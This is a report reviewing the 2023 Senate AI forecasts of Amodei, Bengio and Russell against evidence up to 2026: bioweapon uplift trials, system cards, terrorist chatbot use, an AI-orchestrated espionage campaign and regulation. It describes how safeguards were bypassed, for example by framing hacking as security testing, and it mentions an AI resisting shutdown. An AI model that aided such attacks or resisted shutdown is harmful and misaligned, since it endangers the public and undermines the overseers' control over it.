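# The AI Forecasts of Bengio, Amodei and Russell at the July 2023 Senate Hearing, and How They Held Up

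## What did the three witnesses predict, and by when?

On 25 July 2023, three AI researchers told a US Senate subcommittee how dangerous they thought the technology might become, and how soon. The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation." Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. ChatGPT had been public for eight months, and four days earlier seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Blumenthal called those commitments unenforceable and said he wanted the hearing to help him write laws.

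Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping develop deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote a widely used AI textbook and had spent a decade studying how to keep control of machines more capable than their makers. All three witnesses submitted written statements, read shorter ones aloud under oath, and then took questions. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that some of their written forecasts differed from what they said aloud.

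Much of the discussion was about large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Amodei's main forecast was about biological weapons. Bengio's was about human-level AI, which he defined as AI "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". Russell preferred the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), for machines that match or exceed people "in every relevant dimension". His definition is stricter than Bengio's because it could exclude a system that beat people at most mental work but failed badly at the rest.

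### Amodei on biological weapons

Amodei grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. He said bias and misinformation were already here, while AI that might threaten humanity as a whole was further off. He spent most of his time on medium-term risks, which he expected in two to three years, especially those involving biology. He told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook, and that this is part of what keeps people safe. Anthropic had studied the matter for six months with biosecurity experts and found that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this finding to make his forecast.

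*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023) gives one of several versions of the forecast. It describes "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI systems could supply every step that was still missing, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". By guardrails Amodei meant measures such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and building systems to catch users who make them. Without these, he wrote, AI "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale attack.

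When Amodei read his opening statement aloud, he left out the "if" clause. He kept the substantial risk and the two to three years, and spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". A few sentences later he mentioned that Anthropic had put mitigations in its own models, but the prediction no longer depended on mitigation. Anthropic restored the condition the next day in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a blog post about the biology study, which said the risks might become real in two to three years "rather than five or more", and only "if unmitigated". It is probably fairest to hold him to the written version of his statement.

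Amodei's wording grew firmer under questioning. He told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". "Likely" ordinarily means more than a 50% chance, while a risk can be "substantial" at much lower odds.

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do right away. Amodei asked for mandatory testing, urged speed, and named years: "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024." He added that without something in place to restrain what people can do with AI systems, "we're going to have a really bad time." "Target" could refer to a deadline for the rules or to the arrival of the danger, though "some chance of 2024" sounds more like the danger. Either way, he again made his warning conditional on a lack of restraints, though in looser terms than before, and the end of 2026 is five months past the end of his two-to-three-year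 window.

He made a vaguer forecast about "truly autonomous" AI, meaning systems that act in the world by themselves. He said AutoGPT, a program that turned chatbots into agents on the internet, was not very effective yet but was "a taste of the future". He expected the risks from truly autonomous models to take more than two to three years to arrive, but said it "might not be a whole lot more than that". Later in the hearing he called the gap "some unspecified period".

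### Bengio on human-level AI

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) wrote that he used to expect human-level AI in a few decades to a century, but now thought it plausible "within a few years to a couple of decades". ChatGPT's success had changed his mind because it came from adding data and computing power to methods that were not in themselves revolutionary. He still thought that AI lacked some aspects of reasoning, but his own research led him to believe that a breakthrough there could be close.

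The five-year figure people associate with his testimony is at the early end of this range. He wrote that "the shorter timeframe, say within 5 years, is particularly worrisome" because governments and scientists would probably need much longer than that to prepare. He did not say how likely it was.

Elsewhere in the same document, he went further and wrote of "a significant probability that superhuman AI is just a few years away", meaning AI that surpasses people in most cognitive tasks. He also wrote that loss of control, in which an AI system comes to resist being switched off, could emerge "in as little as a few years". Bengio expected hardly any gap between human-level and superhuman AI. Digital systems can copy themselves and pool what they learn across many computers, so he thought a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would probably surpass people quickly.

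Bengio gave numbers eighteen days after the hearing, in a blog post titled *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He put human-level AI at "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence", or August 2028 to August 2043. If he meant to split the remaining 10% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave only about a 5% chance to human-level AI in under five years. This is hard to reconcile with the "significant probability" he gave in July to superhuman AI in "just a few years", unless "a few" meant six or seven. He may not have had precise odds in mind then.

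### Russell, who gave no date

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell reported other people's dates for AGI but gave none of his own. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, had once thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but now said 5 to 20. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would not be surprised to see something like AGI within the next decade. An unnamed leading researcher, quoted by the investor Ian Hogarth in the *Financial Times*, thought it was "possible from now onwards". Russell also wrote that every AI researcher he had talked to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than they used to think.

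He thought language models were probably a piece of the AGI puzzle, but that adding more data and computing power was "unlikely by itself to lead to AGI". He said several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing, and that "predicting when these missing pieces will be found is very difficult".

Russell followed this with a cautionary story about Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time. On 11 September 1933, someone asked Rutherford whether people might unlock the energy of the atom in 25 or 30 years, and he dismissed the idea as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity, and that it is better to prepare early, even if there turns out to be time to spare.

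### How the dates shrank

Amodei was the only witness whose written statement dated the most severe biological dangers, and he put them two to three years away. That forecast was first shortened before any witness had spoken. In his opening remarks Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, said that "a number of you" put the dangers two years away, and that it might be less.

Later, Blumenthal said of superhuman AI, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away", and suggested it was "perhaps just a couple of years away". None of the three had said that. Amodei answered first and talked about biological and autonomous risks. Bengio then politely corrected the date, saying there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that it could take a few years or "a couple of decades", since nobody can predict research. Russell, who had given no date, did not challenge the remark.

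Some of the press coverage lost as much detail. *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, in the Indianapolis business newspaper IBJ, opened with Amodei's fear of AI-made bioweapons "in as little as two years" and gave "two or three years" only near the end. It mentioned Bengio's worry about "the shorter timeline" but left out the five years he attached to it. The Reuters report *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (Bartz, 2023) kept Amodei's "grave threat" and the label "medium-term" but dropped both the two to three years and the words "substantial risk". Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) had Amodei warning that AI is much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence, which is nearer to Bengio's testimony than to Amodei's. The Washington Times (2023) published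 a careful summary on the day of the hearing, which kept the substantial risk, the two to three years and the admission that current tools were unreliable.

### What would count as right or wrong

The table sets out the forecasts as the witnesses made them, counting from the day of the hearing.

| Forecast | Speaker | Condition | Window | What would count as right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
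| AI can fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon | Amodei | No adequate guardrails (written); none stated (spoken opening) | July 2025 to July 2026 | Right if models with their safeguards off can take unskilled people through the hard steps. Wrong if the best models of July 2026 still leave gaps. |
| "A really bad time" from biological misuse | Amodei, near the end of the hearing | Nothing restrains what people can do with AI | 2025 and 2026, with some chance of 2024; ends December 2026 | Right if restraints are missing and serious harm follows. Wrong if they are missing and it does not. Untested if restraints work. |
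| Risks from truly autonomous AI | Amodei, answering questions | None stated | Not much later than the biological risks; no end date | Right if such systems become hard to control soon after July 2026. Without an end date, almost nothing would prove it wrong. |
| Human-level AI | Bengio | None stated | A few years to a couple of decades, so until about 2043; the five-year case ends in July 2028 | The five-year case comes true if AI matches people on most cognitive tasks by July 2028. If it does not, the wider range still stands. |
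| "Significant probability" of superhuman AI | Bengio | None stated | "Just a few years"; no end date | Right, loosely, if AI surpasses people in most cognitive tasks before about 2030. A miss would count against it only mildly. |
| More data and computing power alone are unlikely to produce AGI | Russell | No new conceptual breakthroughs | None | Wrong if a larger model with no new ideas in it matches people in every relevant dimension. |

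Several of these forecasts are hard to score. In a class published by Edge (2015), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, complained about pundits who make dramatic claims without specifying "the conditions, or a time frame, or likelihood", so that nobody can check the claims. Amodei's written forecast has a condition and a time frame but no likelihood, because "substantial risk" could mean 20% or 70%. If it meant 20%, the forecast would fail to come true four times in five even if Amodei had judged the odds perfectly. "Could" is worse, since it is compatible with almost any outcome.

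Even when a forecast gives a probability, one outcome cannot refute it. A passage from *Superforecasting*, included in Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, describes a prediction market that gave the US Supreme Court a 75% chance of striking down Obamacare. The court upheld the law, and a journalist declared the forecast wrong, although it had allowed a 25% chance of that result. An outcome can still change how much trust a forecaster deserves, especially when people can directly test the underlying claim, such as whether a model can explain a given laboratory step.

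For misuse, it helps to consider capability, restraint and harm separately. Capability is what a model can do to help someone build a weapon if nothing stops it. Restraint is whatever does stop it, which includes more than one company's safeguards. Amodei warned that bad actors might steal a model, build their own, or adapt an openly released one. Harm is what people have actually done with AI's help.

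Experts' risk estimates depend heavily on how much mitigation they assume. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. When they assumed pragmatic mitigations, only five risks remained above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks.

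Amodei's written forecast is about what AI models would be able to do without adequate safeguards. He never predicted an attack by a given date, and the closest he came was "a really bad time". The absence of an attack in 2025 and 2026 would therefore be little evidence by itself of whether he was right, because the models might have been too weak, the safeguards might have held, or the few people who want to start an epidemic might not have tried.

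## Can AI now supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon?

Researchers can test AI models' abilities without waiting for an attack. Amodei based his forecast on Anthropic's biology study and his expectation that AI would keep improving at its recent pace.

### Amodei's two grounds

Anthropic's study used red teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a system. The experts spent more than 150 hours on a model without the safety monitoring applied to its public version. In its blog post about the study, Anthropic reported that the models of the time could sometimes produce detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert's level. This was rare in most areas but not all, and larger models seemed to do better. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible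 tasks possible. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish. It also had not yet measured how much faster the model was than a search engine, a comparison it called "a very important experiment" and left for later.

Amodei also based his forecast on how quickly AI systems were becoming more powerful. He told the senators that a system's power is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. A doubling every two years is about 1.4 times a year, so his slowest rates give 2 × 1.4 × 2, or roughly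 6 times a year. His fastest give 5 × 2 × 2, or 20 times. These rates compound to between 32 and 400 times over two years, and between about 180 and 8,000 times over three. In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Blumenthal cites the same three factors as a reason why the worst dangers might be less than two years away.

Even if the growth rates were exactly right, they measure the resources that go into a model, and nobody has a formula for converting those into skill at biology. Accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to resources, and the relationship is especially hard to predict when a job has many steps that all have to work. If a model gives correct advice on each of ten steps 80% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 11% of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 95%, it will get all ten right about 60% of the time. A fairly small improvement could therefore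 make a useless assistant useful, but the growth rates can't be used to predict when that will happen or whether a beginner could carry out the advice.

### Was a chatbot better than a search engine?

Bengio and Russell both cited a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave them relevant information, but no comparison group tried the same task with a search engine. Critics raised the same problem with the 2023 warnings in general, arguing that much of the alarming information might already have been easy to find online.

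RAND (2024), an American research institute, had teams of researchers play attackers and plan a biological attack under realistic constraints. It randomly assigned some teams to use a language model and the internet, and the others to use only the internet. A panel of experts then scored the plans, and RAND found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans.

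This result was reassuring about the models of summer 2023, but it hardly contradicts Amodei, who had told the senators that those models were unreliable. The teams also used models with their ordinary safeguards in place, so the trial probably measured somewhat less than the models' full ability.

### The thresholds of 2025

By early 2025 the models were much better at answering questions. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was less clear how much such a model could help a beginner. In March 2025 Anthropic described a small controlled study in which novices who used its latest model did somewhat better than novices who didn't. But even the best plan produced with the model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

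In May, Anthropic put its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections on a new model, Claude Opus 4. It did this because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the background note to *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, a question on the prediction site Manifold. In July, OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, its label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution.

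Both decisions came almost exactly two years after the hearing, at the start of the period Amodei had forecast. Each company had established only that its model might have crossed the threshold. That possibility was a sensible reason to add safeguards, but it is weak evidence that the forecast was right, particularly since Amodei runs one of the two companies.

### Novices at a computer

Two larger trials, published in February 2026, tested whether the models' knowledge could help people with little experience of biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could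 program, usually did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Participants with AI could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so it more than tripled. Novices with AI still got most questions wrong, as did the experts. On the virology troubleshooting test that o3 had done so well on, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15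 to 30 minutes per question.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the AI scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. Many novices checked the models' answers or compared one model with another, and they may have rejected good advice in the process. If so, they could do much better by learning to use the models well, even if the models never improved.

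AI made no clear difference in one set of tasks, for which all participants had been given the key scientific paper in advance. Those without AI scored slightly higher (58%) than those with it (53%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helped in other tasks partly by finding the right literature. But the result is hard to interpret, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set of tasks and the models refused some requests.

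### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 beginners worked in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. All worked without human guidance on five harmless tasks that together modelled building a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

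Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI made a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

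Other results show signs of a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On one routine task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it, but a fivefold or tenfold effect from these models looks unlikely.

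Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial made the work easier than a real attacker would find it by providing an equipped laboratory and the materials, and by splitting the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. But its participants were complete beginners with only eight weeks, and a real attacker might have more time or some training. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

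It is also unclear how much extra danger a given uplift would bring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably thought other obstacles would remain, such as how few people want to start one.

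### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The two trials used many of the same models but got very different results. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe a technique correctly to someone who still gets it wrong. If this is the main barrier, better models will not help novices much. The other explanation is that the models of 2025 often gave bad advice, and newer models could give better advice.

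In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one task that began with a purely computational problem, choosing the right materials from a list. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 went on to complete the task, which made it look as though nearly everyone had the knowledge and most lacked the skill.

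Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right materials and a suitable method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. The models were partly responsible for the failures because they had frequently given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

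The 41% is probably a little high, since people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Lack of skill was clearly a barrier too, because 17 of the 29 made the right choices and still failed, but it was a lower barrier than the original figures suggested.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, another SecureBio article, complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from simple manual techniques to the judgement of a veteran scientist. They estimate that a beginner can learn the manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience would do little to prevent them.

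The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group taught themselves a routine task that the researchers had expected to be difficult for beginners, but 144 of the 153 participants failed to finish the core sequence in eight weeks. Single techniques seem fairly easy to learn, but getting several to work in a row is much harder. An attacker with a year might manage it, but the trial was too short to test that.

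Automation could eventually make the argument less important. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can increasingly do some biological design work themselves, whereas earlier models only explained how to use the software. This helps both experts and beginners test many more designs. Automation of physical work is further behind. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and fix some of its breakdowns, and Turner points out that the experiment did not test whether novices could use the laboratory for anything dangerous.

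### The newest models

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, five weeks after Amodei's window closed. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. This is a considerably stronger statement than in May 2025, when Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that a model was over its threshold. The public version of the successor released in November still has strong biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers the less restricted version only to organisations that apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

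OpenAI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, are similar where they overlap. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which two leading pandemic scientists tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards. They reported that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel. In another test, the model ran weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, but OpenAI has not decided what score would be worrying. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine laboratory tasks, partly because existing benchmarks rely on images and charts chosen for scientific papers, while real experiments fail and produce ambiguous results.

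AI models' weakness at inventing new threats hardly counts against Amodei's forecast, because he was worried about many more people being able to carry out an attack, and a known weapon would be enough for that. His accuracy depends more on what he meant by "all the missing pieces". If he meant only the knowledge that people could not get from Google or textbooks, he was probably close to right, because models were outscoring most virologists by 2025, and by September 2026 his own company thought its model could help a person with basic training make a weapon. But he also said that this could widen the range of people with the "technical capability" to attack, and those people would need to succeed in a laboratory. The one large trial of whether AI helps people do laboratory work found at most a modest benefit, though the models it tested are now more than a year old. "Meaningfully help"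 is also a lower standard than supplying everything that is missing.

### A bet on Amodei's words

A small number of people have been betting play money on this forecast on Manifold. The market, *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, quotes Amodei's opening statement, and the bet is on whether his concern will come true by the end of 2026. A private model would count, but a model that gives only a high-level plan without the important details would not.

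The probability on Manifold was 64% in April 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their threshold decisions, and still 64% at the end of October, after both announcements. The question had 20 traders and the same total volume of bets on both dates, so apparently nobody traded in between, and the unchanged probability probably doesn't reflect how people judged the news.

A user asked early on how the question could be settled. He doubted that a lab would clearly announce such a capability, and expected at most a vague statement about a model's "extensive capacity to aid with bioweapon production". The question's creator agreed that this would be too vague to count. He said he would lean towards YES if a company announced that rigorous experiments had shown a model to have expert-level knowledge of how to commit bioterrorism, which he thought was roughly equivalent to Anthropic's ASL-3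 or OpenAI's high-risk category.

Both companies have since applied those labels, but as precautions, without the experimental proof he had in mind. Anthropic's September 2026 statement is firmer, but its phrase "could meaningfully help" sounds a lot like the wording he had rejected. He could reasonably resolve the question either way.

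## Have the attacks come, and have the restraints?

Amodei warned of "a really bad time" in 2025 and 2026 if restraints were lacking. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a large-scale biological attack in which AI helped. But people had used chatbots to prepare conventional attacks, and one alleged terrorist cell had consulted ChatGPT while trying to make a poison.

### The nearest biological case

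In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up an alleged plot to poison crowds with ricin, a toxin found in castor beans. India's National Investigation Agency charged three people in May 2026, including a doctor from Hyderabad. He allegedly turned his home into a secret ricin laboratory, according to Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026). Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) reports that he followed detailed instructions from a handler abroad, and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. Investigators concluded that he had not yet isolated any ricin (Alexe, *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, 2026).

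A counter-extremism researcher suggested to the German broadcaster DW that an AI's real help can be judged by whether it provided something the person could not have found otherwise. The Indian case probably fails this test. The doctor had medical training, a handler and a search engine, and nothing public suggests that ChatGPT told him anything he couldn't have learned from them. Ricin plots also predate chatbots. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s, nearly one a year. None caused mass casualties, because the ricin was generally crude and impure.

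Conventional cases are more common. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In one American case, a man bombed a fertility clinic, killing himself and injuring four others. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He had also looked up explosives on his phone, so it is again unclear what the AI added.

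Some groups use AI much more heavily. A Cambridge researcher interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, some of whom said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons. She found that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. One faction used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles, as people had done in a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, so even if the advice was good, the fighters still needed practice.

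### What two quiet years prove

Security analysts usually break a terrorist threat into intent and capability, according to the European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024). More capability produces no attacks if nobody has the intent. Biological weapons have always been rare in terrorism, accounting for 0.02% of historical attacks according to a study cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*.

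A short period without an attack is weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a large biological attack would happen once every 50 years on average if AI had no effect, and once every ten years if AI raised the risk. The chance of no attack in 2025 and 2026 would be about 96% in the first case and 82% in the second. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely would still give the second a 46% chance after two years without an attack.

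The apparent lack of attacks doesn't show that safeguards worked, either. Showing that would require evidence that people seriously tried to build a weapon, were refused help, and could not find another way. Companies can count refusals, but they often can't tell whether a request came from a terrorist, a student or a novelist.

### Hacking came sooner

Amodei's written testimony also named cyberattacks, for which the evidence of harm is much stronger. Anthropic described one case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Hackers whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting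 through stolen data. It also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. The hackers had got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

Earlier that year, according to Anthropic, a single criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and outside security researchers complained that it had published too little about the espionage campaign for them to verify its claims.

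Hacking probably came first because it needs no laboratory, attackers find out within seconds whether their code works, and many people already make a living from computer crime. By April 2026 Anthropic was worried enough about its Claude Mythos Preview model to limit access to about twelve technology partners, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. *Five Things*, from the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), reports that the company's own testers had concluded the model could combine software flaws into an attack without human guidance.

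### The companies' own safeguards

Most restraints on AI misuse in the United States are voluntary measures by companies. They train models to refuse harmful requests and increasingly control who can use the strongest versions. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI promises vetted institutions access to advanced biology models, which it will monitor and can later withdraw.

Companies also sometimes report users to the police. In June 2026 Brazilian police arrested a farmer after OpenAI alerted the FBI to messages in which he appeared to discuss killing his son. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), based on BBC reporting, says he spent 54 days in custody before his release in August, and that prosecutors had not charged him. His lawyer maintains that he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot, and it is unclear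 whether the alert saved the child's life or led to the jailing of a man who posed no threat.

The safeguards are unreliable. In November 2026, Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in planning a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. Companies usually guard biology more strictly, but those safeguards have failed too. An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its launch, and he said it had explained how to make a pathogen harder to treat and how someone might release it, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

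The developers responded to that report and similar ones by saying that many of the tests used older models and that newer models would refuse the worst requests. They also said the answers did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. That may be true of untrained people, but Amodei's forecast also covered people with some training.

### What the witnesses asked for

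All three witnesses wanted the government to do much more than rely on companies' promises. The table compares their main requests, taken from the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, with the situation in December 2026.

| Request | Who made it | What exists in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests that models must pass before release | Amodei; Russell supported outside testing | Voluntary federal testing |
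| Licences for developers | Bengio, with Russell's support | No federal licence |
| An AI agency | Russell and Bengio; Amodei was open to using existing agencies | No dedicated regulator |
| Removal of unsafe systems from the market | Russell; Amodei agreed that a recall mechanism made sense | No general recall law for AI |
| Compulsory reports of serious failures | All three agreed when Blumenthal suggested it | A California law, but no general federal one |
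| A secure supply chain, from chip-making equipment to stored models | Amodei | Export controls on advanced chips, though the government has let Nvidia sell some to China |

President Biden imposed some restraint in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, but did not require the models to pass. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than three weeks into the two years that Amodei had stressed. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024 to let a federal institute test their models before release, but that agreement was voluntary.

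States have done more. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

The federal government has also improvised. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that flagged messages on most chemistry, biology and hacking topics. Within two days a researcher had bypassed the filters and obtained help with explosives and dangerous chemistry, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. The US government then cited weapons export controls in a demand to Anthropic. These controls are a poor substitute for the recall rule Russell wanted, because they exist to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreigners, while his rule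 would also have covered unsafe systems at home.

Congress is now considering bills closer to what the witnesses requested. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, much as Amodei had proposed.

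Whether Amodei's warning failed depends on which restraints count. He probably meant legal requirements, since he had just asked Congress for mandatory testing. Congress has not passed them, and with a few weeks of 2026 left, the biological disaster has not happened, so on this reading he was wrong. But his wording could also cover companies' filters, monitoring and account bans, which restrain people, even if poorly. If those count, his condition that restraints be absent was never met, and the warning remains untested.

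### Checking DNA orders

Some restraints work no matter which AI model an attacker uses. Laboratories can buy DNA made to order, and many suppliers voluntarily check whether an order resembles something dangerous. In 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt showed why these checks matter. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), he got help from ChatGPT on how to assemble a deadly pathogen and put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, which a colleague took to a White House meeting.

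In June 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make this screening compulsory for sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA. They also wanted sellers to keep records of orders, to help investigators trace an attack. The letter described "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". Dozens of specialists in biology and national security signed it too.

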